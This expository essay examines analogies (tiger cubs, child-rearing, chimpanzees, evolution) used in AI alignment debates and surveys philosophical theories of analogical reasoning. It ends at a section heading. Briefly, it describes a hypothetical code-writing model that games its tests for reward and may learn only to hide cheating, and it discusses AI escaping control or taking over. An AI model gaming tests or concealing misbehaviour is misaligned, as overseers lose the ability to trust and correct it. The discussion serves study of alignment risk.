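# Testing analogies from engineering, biology and security in arguments about AI alignment

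## How analogies are used to argue about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue the aims its developers intend, and of checking that it does. Much of the debate concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so writers often draw analogies with things they know better, such as rockets, nuclear reactors, viruses and animals. Some use these analogies only to make an idea easier to understand, while others draw conclusions from them about how likely an AI is to turn on its makers or how much testing would make it safe.

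Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared humanity to somebody with a "really cute tiger cub" in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (April 2025). He said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the cub will not want to kill once it has grown up.

Hinton's remark about tiger cubs explains how something can be harmless while it is weak and dangerous once it is strong, so that its early behaviour is a poor guide to its later behaviour. It also conveys how the situation feels, and Hinton offered it as the best way to understand AI "emotionally". But a listener can just as easily take it as an argument that because gentle cubs grow into tigers that kill, and today's AI seems gentle, tomorrow's AI will probably kill. That argument needs much more support. Tigers grow up dangerous because they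 inherit a predator's body and instincts, and anyone who argues from them needs to explain what plays the same part in a computer program.

The way a remark is used can change as people repeat it. Fortune (2025) retold this one in August with the cub and the warning but without the word "emotionally".

### Training and inner misalignment

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers with gradient descent rather than by hand. This method measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats.

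A toy model with a single parameter, *w*, is enough to see the procedure. It predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*, and the training example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, so the right value of *w* is 3. The rule for each step is:

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope of the error)

If *w* starts at 1, the model predicts 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes up by 0.8 to 1.8, the prediction becomes 3.6, and the error drops to 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07.

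A language model goes through the same process with billions of parameters at once. At first, the error measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Developers then train it further with rewards for answers that people like. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described how this works in a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. People rate only a small fraction of what the model does. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those ratings and supplies the reward every time.

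Gradient descent keeps whatever settings score well, but it does not specify what the system aims for. Two networks can score equally well for different reasons. Researchers call it inner misalignment when a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Cotra gave the example of a model that writes code. It cheats by tailoring its program to the tests instead of solving the problem, and gets a reward because nobody notices. Later, somebody spots the trick and penalises it, and the model then writes proper code. The penalty may have removed the inclination to cheat, or it may have taught the model to avoid the kinds of cheating that people catch. The new code looks the same either way. Cotra said she did not know what tests would convince her that a model had a deeply rooted motivation not to escape human control, and she called this, in some sense, "the whole heart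 of the alignment problem".

People often base their guesses about the outcome on a comparison. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some think of raising a child. The parents miss a few stolen sweets but catch most of them, and the child grows into an adult who still feels that going behind people's backs isn't worth it. Others imagine supervisors who are much less clever than the system they supervise, so that deceit becomes the better strategy if they reward the wrong thing even once in 10,000 times. Cotra said that these perspectives lead to "very different estimates of risk", and that she knew of little experimental work to decide between them. With so little evidence, people's estimates depended partly on which comparison they chose.

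### The parts of an analogy

The familiar case in an analogy is the source, and the case under discussion is the target. In Hinton's analogy, the source is a tiger cub and the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument: source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature or a similar one, though this conclusion never follows with certainty.

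A standard example comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in two columns, and Reid's argument, narrowed to Mars, looks like this in her layout:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the Sun | orbits the Sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
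| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

Hesse called the relations that run across the table horizontal, such as the similarity between Earth's moon and Mars's moons. Vertical relations run down a column and connect facts about the same planet, such as any causal link between having a moon and supporting life. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences, such as Mars's thin air, the negative analogy.

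Reid's horizontal relations are all sound, but the vertical ones are weak because the table gives no reason to think that any of the shared features produces life. The Moon travels round the Sun along with the Earth, turns on its axis and obeys gravity, and nothing lives there. Adding more rows of the same kind would not strengthen the argument much, though philosophers disagree about what would. Reid advised against relying on analogy wherever more direct evidence is available.

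The tiger cub analogy fits the same layout. On the positive side, the cub and today's AI are both appealing and growing in power, and neither has a mind that its keeper can easily read. The negative analogy is long, and some of the differences make AI easier to control than a tiger, while others make it harder. Developers can alter a network's parameters directly, which no tiger owner can do to a tiger's brain, but a program, unlike a tiger, can copy itself.

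People call the conclusions of such arguments "plausible" in two senses. In the probabilistic sense, a plausible claim has some degree of probability. John Stuart Mill thought of analogy this way, holding that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the modal sense, calling a claim plausible means that there are enough grounds to investigate it, without specifying how probable it is.

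Pharmacology has a clear example of the modal sense, in which an analogy justifies testing a conclusion but not yet believing it. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this.

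L. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "suggestive" because it claims so little, while Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. Hinton's tiger cub analogy is similar. He puts the risk that AI will eventually take control at 10% to 20%, according to CBS News, and no fact about tiger cubs could produce that number. But the analogy can give a reason to find out whether good behaviour in a weak system lasts when the system becomes strong.

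### Barnett's objection

The best-known criticism of these analogies is Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (January 2024), which collected ten comparisons from writers and interviews. Stuart Russell had likened advanced AI to a superior alien species that people invite to be their slaves, Joe Carlsmith had compared it to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain, and Ezra Klein had compared it to something that coders summon through a portal. Barnett argues that such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AIs work, yet leave the audience with the impression that the speaker has a definite and credible model. Audiences then mistake illustrations for arguments, and speakers often intend this.

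The other half of the objection concerns which analogies people choose. Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming and may still "tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that misalignment is logically possible, but showing that it is likely requires explaining why AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog. Barnett raised the same difficulty about comparisons between training and human evolution, and asked why people did not compare training with the learning a person does within one lifetime.

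Barnett's point about how analogies are selected is stronger than the claim that audiences mistake illustrations for arguments, because anyone can check whether a writer has given a reason for comparing AI to one animal rather than another. The second claim is about how readers react, but Barnett supported it with quotations and personal impressions. The ten quotations also lack context, so it is hard to tell which of the speakers were arguing at all.

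Barnett's contrast between what is logically possible and what is likely also leaves out claims that are more than barely possible but have no probability attached to them, such as Schaumann's guess before the tests. The chimpanzee analogy may give a reason to run experiments on trained systems even if it gives no reason to expect a bad result.

In the post, Barnett argued that people use analogies to explain a new concept, to give someone a mental picture, or to supply an example from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which one can calculate a base rate. Barnett accepted the first two uses as long as nobody treats the explanations or pictures as arguments. For the third, Barnett proposed searching for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the preferred picture, before calculating the base rate.

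This advice is good but hard to follow. If the reference class is animals that people have reared from infancy, dogs, horses and cattle will far outnumber tigers, and the base rate of lethal attacks will be low. If the class is undomesticated animals stronger than their keepers, it will exclude dogs, and the rate will be much higher. Choosing between these classes requires already having a view on whether training resembles domestication, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

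### Replies to Barnett

David Manheim, replying under Barnett's post, doubted that there was any alternative to analogies, since no theory yet predicts how future AI systems will behave. Barnett had described his own expectations, that people will deliberately shape AIs and absorb them into society, as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim called this reasoning by analogy "with extra steps", and thought it worse in one respect, because an explicit analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is.

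Manheim is right that extrapolation has a source, today's language models, and a target, future systems. It is still a better analogy than most, because people can study the source directly and the target will be developed from it. Its weakness is the assumption that whatever holds for present systems will also hold for much more capable ones. The tiger cub analogy challenges that assumption, but neither analogy can show that the other is wrong.

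Another commenter, RobertM, defended analogies as a fast way to find out where people disagree, because they convey a lot of information in few words. The interview that the chimpanzee analogy comes from supports his point. Cotra and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also discussed people who think of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Cotra answered that somebody decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Within a few sentences, the discussion had moved from vague, conflicting comparisons to a specific claim about how developers make AI systems.

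Chris Leong suggested that writers pair analogies by giving one comparison, adding a plausible rival, and explaining which is better or where AI lies between them. Leong thought the interview had done this with the chimpanzee and Google Maps. Barnett answered that informed optimists do not think of AI as Google Maps, so the rival was too easy to beat. It seems fair to require writers who use this method to let the other side choose its own comparison.

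Hinton has since offered an analogy that competes with his comparison of AI to a tiger. Zhao (2025) reports that Hinton now thinks the safest course is to design AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her infant, and that he regards a baby's control of its mother as the only case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. A single case is a very small reference class. Still, the two analogies are more useful together than either is alone. Evolution gave both the tiger and the mother their instincts, so both analogies raise the question of which motives training gives an AI, though neither answers it.

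*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the fullest recent use of such comparisons. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes it, the book contends that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything and that success would end life on Earth. The book likens AI training to evolution, and most of its chapters open with an allegory or are fiction.

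Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that these parables are used in place of evidence. They criticize a passage about people who try to enslave dragons, in which it makes little difference whether the dragons mature quickly or slowly. They reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. Yet their own essay compares AI with cars and planes, genetically enhanced humans, and Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. Cars, planes and Microsoft at least have histories that a reader can look up. Whether those histories are relevant to AI depends on why cars became safer and what keeps Microsoft in check, and on whether the same causes would affect a machine that could outthink its makers.

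## What philosophers say makes an analogy support its conclusion

Anyone who argues from AI's similarities to a tiger or a car needs a way to tell which similarities support the conclusion. The simplest answer is that they all add a little support. John Stuart Mill defended a version of this view in 1843, and many later accounts start from its flaws.

### Counting similarities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a probability of 0.9 that the second has any further property of the first. He added that people must already know a good deal about both things, as botanists do when they guess at the traits of a newly discovered plant. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod compared the known properties to balls drawn at random from an urn. If most of the balls drawn so far are white, most of the rest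 probably are too.

Mill's ratio depends on how one counts. Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, and one could count that as a single similarity or as several, since each planet has a year, follows a closed path and gets its light from the Sun. The choice changes the ratio even though the planets are the same. In *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021) extend the problem with an argument from W. V. Quine. If any set of objects counts as a property, every pair of objects shares the same number of properties. Counting only the properties that group similar things together would avoid this, but it would make the definition of similarity circular. Walliser and colleagues conclude that two things are similar only in some particular respect. For example, the Venice of the north is Bruges if the comparison is about canals, but Antwerp if it is about commercial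 power.

Another problem with Harrod's urn is that people arguing about an analogy do not randomly choose which features to compare, since advocates list similarities and critics list differences.

In 1964 Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to Mill's reasoning that doesn't depend on miscounting or bias. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with", meaning "has the same length as", among line segments. The two relations share three features: everything matches itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. By Mill's reasoning, the three shared features should make it at least slightly more likely that congruent line segments gather in groups too, which is absurd.

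Mill could answer that he had set aside resemblances known to be irrelevant, as these plainly are. But this answer concedes that resemblance alone doesn't support the conclusion. The support then depends on which similarities are relevant, and Mill's ratio gives no way to identify them.

### Hesse's three requirements

Mary Hesse, who introduced the two-column layout for analogies, tried to say what relevance consists in. In 1966 she proposed that an acceptable analogical argument in science must meet three requirements:

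- **Material analogy.** The source and the target share observable properties, and not only a mathematical form.
- **Causal condition.** In the source, the shared features have a causal connection with the feature that the argument projects, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.
- **No essential difference.** The known differences do not include any of the source's essential properties or causal relations.

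The theory that heat is a fluid illustrates these requirements. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, scientists found that heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, much as a fluid flows from where it is concentrated to where it is not. From this resemblance, they concluded that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. For a long time the argument met Hesse's requirements, because anyone could observe the flow, and heat being a substance would help to explain it.

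By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work and work into heat, so heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, and Hesse therefore counted this as an essential difference that made the analogy unacceptable. But the philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), points out that the analogy had seemed quite strong until people learned these facts. A scientist who applied Hesse's requirements would have known what to look for, but could not have caught the mistake without the experiments.

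All three requirements also exclude some good arguments. Requiring a material analogy rules out those that start from a shared equation. Ohm's law for an electric current and Poiseuille's law for an ideal fluid in a pipe have the same form:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant

Hesse called a match in formal structure a formal analogy and did not think it was enough by itself to support a conclusion. Yet mathematicians argue by analogy without any observable similarities, and physicists have often relied on shared equations. Norton's example is gravity and electrostatics, whose fields obey the same law apart from a sign.

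The standard objection to the causal condition comes from Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including that both give light, move swiftly along a crooked path, pass through metals, melt them, kill animals and smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, and Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction. He based his guess only on the agreement between lightning and the fluid wherever he could compare them, and he called for an experiment to test it.

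Franklin's argument was a good one, even though it fails the causal condition. The twelve properties he listed gave some reason to think that lightning and the laboratory fluid were the same thing, in which case whatever attracts one should attract the other. Achinstein's list gives no such reason to think that swans and line segments are the same thing, and Mill's ratio doesn't capture this difference.

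Hesse did not define an "essential" difference, and whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion, so it makes little sense to call an analogy good or bad before knowing what someone wants to conclude from it. For example, suppose someone compares heat to water and infers that a gap in the wall will let the warmth out of a house. This inference requires heat to flow from warm places to cold ones, which it does. But if they infer from the same comparison that a steam engine gives off as much heat as it takes in, they will be wrong, because that requires heat to be conserved, and it isn't.

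### Gentner's structure mapping

Applying Hesse's causal condition requires knowing what causes what. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of how people interpret analogies. The theory relies only on how people organise their knowledge of each case. It separates attributes, which describe one thing ("the Sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the Sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, such as the Sun's attraction causing the planet to revolve.

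Gentner's main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom to the solar system. People who hear it discard the sun's attributes, such as being yellow. They keep the relations "attracts", "revolves around" and "is more massive than", but drop "is hotter than", although it is the same kind of relation as "is more massive than". Gentner's explanation, which she called the systematicity principle, is that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system rather than isolated ones.

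The equations make the system visible. The force between the Sun and a planet, and the force between a nucleus and an electron, are:

F = G × (mass of Sun × mass of planet) / distance²

F = k × (charge of nucleus × charge of electron) / distance²

*G* and *k* are constants, and the second formula gives the size of the force. In both cases each body's acceleration equals the force divided by its mass, so the lighter body does most of the moving. Changing the masses would change which body revolves around which. The equations don't include temperature, so "is hotter than" isn't connected to the other relations, and the analogy doesn't carry it over.

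Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports wide agreement among psychologists that people prefer connected systems in this way. But a comparison between Antarctica and Mars suggests that a more systematic match does not make a conclusion more plausible.

An analogy can be more systematic without making its conclusion more plausible. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 Christopher McKay drew an analogy with Mars, where simple life might also exist. Mars is very cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically than it matches ancient Mars. But cold tends to prevent life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. The extra match should therefore count against life on Mars today, rather than make it more plausible than life there in the distant past.

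This counterexample refutes systematicity as a measure of how good an argument is, but it counts less against Gentner's theory of interpretation. Gentner noted in 1983 that working out what an analogy conveys is separate from accepting it. In the 2025 article she adds that the resulting inferences must not contradict existing information about the target. That check would not solve the problem in the Mars example, because low temperatures make life there less likely but do not contradict the inference that it exists. Seeing why the colder match is worse requires knowing that cold hinders life, and the structure of the comparison does not include that information unless someone adds it.

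### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry that raises many of these objections, also defends his own theory. In his doctoral dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* (1994), he widened Hesse's causal condition to include logical, explanatory and statistical connections, and by 2010 he had developed this into what he calls the articulation model. He gives a compact version in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020).

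The model's first condition, prior association, requires the arguer to state clearly how the known similarities are connected to the projected feature in the source. Its other condition, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no compelling reason to think that the same kind of connection could not hold in the target.

The person making the argument first spells out the connection in the source and identifies the critical factors, which are the features that play an essential part in it. They then look in the target for a counterpart to each factor. The argument passes if at least one counterpart is known to be present and none is known to be absent, even if some haven't been checked yet. A critical factor whose counterpart is known to be absent is a critical difference, and it makes the argument fail.

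Achinstein's swan analogy fails at the start because the logical properties of "has the same colour as" have no connection to the habit of gathering in groups. Hinton's tiger cub analogy does better because the connection in the source is clear. The cub's inherited instincts are a critical factor, and a critic can try to show that nothing in an AI corresponds to them.

The kind of connection determines which differences are critical. When the connection is a mathematical proof, a difference matters only if it affects something the proof uses. In a causal prediction, a difference matters if the target lacks one of the causes or contains something that would counteract them, which is why the cold on Mars is important and its colour is not. In an explanatory analogy, the argument is that similar observations in the source and target have similar explanations, so the observations have to match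 closely enough for the same kind of explanation to work. Critical differences are hardest to identify when there is only a correlation, as in Franklin's case, because nobody yet knows which of the shared features matter.

#### Rectangles and boxes

Bartha illustrates the model with a problem from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

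To articulate the connection, one has to give the proof for rectangles. Call the sides *x* and *y*. Since the perimeter is fixed, the two sides add up to a constant, *c*, and *y* = *c* − *x*. The area is therefore:

area = *x*(*c* − *x*)

The slope of this expression is *c* − 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = *c*/2. The other side is then *c*/2 as well, so the best rectangle is a square. With a perimeter of 20, for example, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of 24.

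The critical factors are the formula for area, the formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and the rule that a maximum occurs where the slope is zero. Each has a counterpart for boxes: a formula for volume, three sides that add up to a constant, and a similar rule for expressions with two variables. Boxes have faces, depth and twelve edges, which rectangles lack, but the proof for rectangles does not depend on their absence. Hesse would probably have had to count the extra dimension as an essential difference, but on Bartha's account it is harmless and the guess about cubes is worth pursuing.

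The guess is also correct. If the sides are *x*, *y* and *c* − *x* − *y*, then:

volume = *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*)

The slope is zero in both variables only when *x* and *y* are each *c*/3. The remaining side is then also *c*/3, so the box is a cube. For example, when the edges have a total length of 36, the cube is 3 by 3 by 3 and has a volume of 27, while a 2 by 3 by 4 box with the same total has a volume of 24.

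In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha fixes the surface area of the box instead of the total length of its edges. The cube still has the largest volume, but the analogy with rectangles is less direct. A rectangle's perimeter is a sum of sides, whereas a box's surface area is a sum of products of sides, so a critic could ask whether the two correspond. An advocate might reply that each measures the boundary of its shape. Bartha accepts that such questions need judgement and that his model cannot settle them mechanically.

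#### How demanding the model is

Walliser and colleagues object that this leaves too much to judgement. They say terms such as "critical" and "relevant" are ambiguous, and that Bartha does not show how his criteria combine to produce a precise conclusion. They propose that people state a background assumption linking the shared properties to the one being inferred, then believe the conclusion as strongly as they believe the assumption. An earlier proposal by Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who compared advanced AI to an alien species, shows what such an assumption might look like. Suppose that a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine its value. Then anyone who knows the value of one car can infer the value of another that matches it on all six.

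That is much more precise than Bartha's model, but people seldom have such a rule when they need an analogy. For example, researchers who test drugs on animals do not know every factor that affects the result, and they run the tests partly to catch reactions that nobody predicted.

A more serious worry is that the model is too easy to satisfy. One known counterpart is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference, so an argument can pass because people know very little about the target. Mill, by contrast, thought that ignorance weakened an analogy. Bartha replies that passing the test establishes only that a conclusion deserves investigation, and he ranks the arguments that pass by the strength of the connection in the source, the extent of the similarities and whether other analogies support the same conclusion.

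Bartha defends the low bar with a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that "problems which are essentially the same must receive essentially the same solution". Bartha weakens this to say that if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have essentially the same solution. This seems right, but for all that someone who knows little enough about them can tell, almost any two problems might be essentially the same. Bartha acknowledges a worry that the argument proves too much.

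### Norton's facts of analogy

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for general criteria. He argues that somebody still has to use intuition at the crucial moment, however elaborate the criteria become. Good and bad analogies can also have exactly the same form. Whales resemble fish, but they do not breathe through gills. Physicists once wrongly inferred that light needs a medium to travel in, which they called the ether, because sound and water waves need one.

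According to Norton, an analogy supports its conclusion when a regularity, which he calls a "fact of analogy", covers both the source and the target. Assessing the argument means investigating whether that regularity holds.

His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610, Galileo watched through a telescope as the edge of the sunlight moved across the Moon. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of the edge, grew, and joined the lit area. He compared this to sunrise on Earth, when light reaches the mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow, and concluded that the bright points were the tops of mountains.

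He also estimated their height. The ray that first touches a peak grazes the Moon at the edge of the sunlight and continues in a straight line, so the ray, the Moon's radius and the line from the Moon's centre to the peak form a right-angled triangle. If the radius is *r* and the peak first lights up at a distance *d* from the edge, then:

height = √(*r*² + *d*²) − *r*

Galileo saw some points light up more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge. In round figures, a radius of 1,000 miles and a distance of 100 miles give a height of just under 5 miles. Galileo's figure for the highest mountains was 4 miles.

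Norton says that similarity does very little in Galileo's argument, even though it looks like a standard argument from similarity. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight create the moving dark patterns on the Moon in the same way as they create shadows on Earth. Given that fact, geometry shows that the Moon has mountains. Galileo could just as well have watched a person turn their head in a room with one lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. He took a risk in accepting the fact, because something other than shadows might have produced the patterns, but he could reduce that risk by observing the Moon more closely, without any theory of analogy.

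The Moon's large dark areas also resemble Earth's seas, but they contain no water. Earth and the Moon are exactly as alike in the argument that these areas are seas as in the one about mountains. The argument about mountains is better supported because the laws of optics apply to both bodies, whereas no law guarantees that a low, dark plain contains water.

A regularity may also support one conclusion but not another. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension helps hold a drop together and contributes energy in proportion to its surface area. The volume of a nucleus is proportional to its number of particles, *A*, so its surface area is proportional to *A*^(2/3), and physicists included an energy term of that form. Electric repulsion between the *Z* protons pushes the nucleus apart. In this model, repulsion overcomes surface tension when *Z*²/*A*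 exceeds about 42. Uranium-238 has 92 protons, so its value is 92²/238, or about 35.6. Because this is close to the limit, the model predicts that uranium is prone to splitting.

In a textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between atomic nuclei and liquid drops, and suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". They tested the model's predictions instead of weighing one list against the other. They found that the model was good at predicting when nuclei split but poor at predicting the energy levels of excited nuclei.

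### Bartha's reply to Norton

Bartha agrees that there is no universal schema for analogies and that Norton is right about Galileo. He also agrees that when an analogy succeeds, people nearly always end up finding a regularity that covers both cases. But he objects that they often do not have one when they first draw the analogy. Norton's account works when the regularity has independent support, but not when the regularity is itself in doubt.

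Bartha illustrates this with an analogy that failed. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and around 1870 George Stokes suggested that atoms might behave like vibrating strings or tuning forks. A string that vibrates at a basic frequency *f* also vibrates at 2*f*, 3*f* and so on, so if the analogy held, hydrogen's frequencies should form simple ratios such as 2 to 3. In 1871 George Stoney found some whole-number ratios, but they involved the numbers 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected frequencies were missing. Quantum mechanics later gave a completely different explanation.

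The fact of analogy here would have been that atoms vibrate like strings. Nobody had independent evidence for that, and the analogy was meant to suggest it as something to test. Under Norton's account, Stokes had no warrant for his idea. Bartha thinks it was reasonable to take the idea seriously until the ratios turned out not to fit it. Similarly, in the box example, someone who already had a theorem covering shapes in any number of dimensions would not need the analogy with rectangles.

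Bartha's view is more convincing when an analogy only suggests what to investigate. But Norton's demand is fair when an analogy is meant to show that a conclusion is true. Someone who can't identify the regularity that covers both cases, or give evidence for it, has little answer to the examples of the ether and the lunar seas. In later work, Bartha links these two uses of analogy to conclusions of different strengths.

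### Three strengths of conclusion

In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha distinguishes the strengths in terms of probability. Write Pr(*H*) for the probability of a hypothesis before a new observation, and Pr(*H* | *E*) for its probability after the observation *E*. An analogy may then support any of these conclusions:

- **High probability:** Pr(*H* | *E*) is above some chosen threshold.
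- **Raised probability:** Pr(*H* | *E*) is greater than Pr(*H*), though it may still be low.
- **Non-negligible prior:** Pr(*H*) is large enough for the hypothesis to deserve testing.

Model ships are an example of the strongest kind of analogy. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude worked out how to use a model to predict the resistance that a full-sized ship meets from the waves and eddies it creates. The model and the ship must have the same value of speed / √(length × gravity), now called the Froude number. This resistance is then proportional to the cube of length. If a ship is 100 metres long and its model is 4 metres long, the ship is 25 times as long. To represent the ship at 10 metres per second, engineers tow the model at 2 metres per second, because speed scales with the square root of length. They then multiply the model's resistance by 25³, or 15,625. The prediction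 is reliable because engineers have good evidence for the law connecting the model to the ship.

Research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement, shows how an analogy can raise a probability. In humans, a fault in the *SMN1* gene causes the disease. People also have a backup gene, *SMN2*, which does the same job imperfectly, and the disease progresses more slowly in those with more working *SMN2*. Mice have only one such gene, with no backup. A mouse with one good copy is healthy, and a mouse with none dies before birth, so no mouse gets the disease naturally.

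The missing backup is a critical difference between mice and humans, which researchers removed by deleting one copy of the mouse gene and altering the other to resemble versions of human *SMN2*. The resulting mice live and develop the disease. The background regularity is that mice and humans share most of their genes, and what researchers know about this gene makes that regularity more specific. Bartha thinks results from these mice can raise the probability of a claim about humans. The research has had considerable success in developing treatments.

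The weakest kind of conclusion is common in archaeology. Christopher Donnan found that potters in the Peruvian Andes mark their pots to tell them apart after sharing a kiln. Clay pots from the ancient Moche culture of the same region have similar marks on their necks. Donnan suggested in 1971 that the Moche marked theirs for the same reason, but he called this only a possible explanation that people could test when they had more data. Other explanations would fit the marks too.

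Analogies often stop at this point for a technical reason. In the standard theory of probability, a hypothesis becomes more probable when somebody learns something new, but an analogy usually draws on facts everyone already knows. One solution is that analogies help set the prior by showing that a hypothesis is serious enough to test. To raise the probability further, researchers need new evidence, perhaps from an experiment on the source.

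### Targets that nobody can observe

Whether such an experiment counts as evidence is most controversial when the target can't be studied directly. Physicists expect black holes to give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, but nobody can detect it from Earth. Physicists can build laboratory systems called "dumb holes", which trap sound roughly as black holes trap light. The equations for the two have the same form. In 2017 Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that observing a counterpart of Hawking radiation in the laboratory could confirm that black holes emit Hawking radiation. They called this analogue confirmation.

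The argument depends on universality, the assumption that the physical differences between the two systems make no difference to the effect. Two years later, together with Stephan Hartmann, they tried a weaker assumption, that universality has some probability between zero and one. If universality holds, the model of the laboratory system is more likely to be adequate, and so is the model of the black hole. Seeing the predicted radiation in the laboratory supports the laboratory model, which makes universality more probable, which makes the black hole model more probable. The conclusion follows mathematically without assuming that universality is true.

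Bartha objects that the strong assumption is still there, hidden in the way the argument connects the two models. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* explains this with an example in which somebody tosses a coin to decide what to put in two boxes. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each box, and if it lands tails, they put in coins biased towards tails. They then take one box away, toss the coin from the other, and get heads. This is evidence that the coin in the missing box is also biased towards heads.

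Suppose that the first toss is fair and that the biased coins land on their favoured side nine times in ten. One result of heads then raises the probability that the missing coin favours heads from 50% to 90%. If a separate toss had decided which coin went into each box, the same result would leave the probability at 50%. The result is evidence about the missing coin only because the procedure guarantees that both coins have the same bias, and the argument about black holes needs something equivalent to that guarantee.

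Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich similarly object that nobody knows whether the framework physicists use to derive Hawking radiation describes black holes at all. They hold that physicists would first have to confirm that black holes and the laboratory system belong to the same class, and an experiment on the laboratory system alone cannot confirm this.

The critics seem right about what the experiment can show by itself, but their objection is weaker when people can observe part of the target. Nobody can deliberately give a patient spinal muscular atrophy, but biologists can compare the genes of mice and humans and check that the relevant mechanism is the same. Bartha suggests that general theory or astronomers' observations of black holes might eventually support the analogy with dumb holes in the same way. Future AI systems are also partly accessible, because developers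 will build them from present systems that people can study.

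## Six questions for testing an analogy

The philosophers' accounts disagree about what makes an analogy good, but between them they identify most of the places where one can go wrong. When the target is AI, six questions cover those places:

1. What exactly is the conclusion, and how strong is it?
2. Is the claim about the source true?
3. What mechanism produces the feature in the source?
4. Does the target have what that mechanism needs, or is there a critical difference?
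5. Do equally close sources point the other way?
6. What does the analogy predict about AI, and does direct evidence already answer it?

The list is a synthesis and does not come from any single author. Shorter lists exist for argument in general. Walton's *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (2014) gives three "critical questions": whether source and target differ in ways that undermine the similarity, whether the conclusion is right in the source, and whether some other case points to a different conclusion. Meinertsen's *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy* (2015) uses four, which identify the two cases, the properties they share, the property in the conclusion, and the connection between those properties. Neither list covers the strength of the conclusion or includes a check against direct evidence about the target. Both matter a good deal in forecasting what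 a technology will do.

### The conclusion and the source

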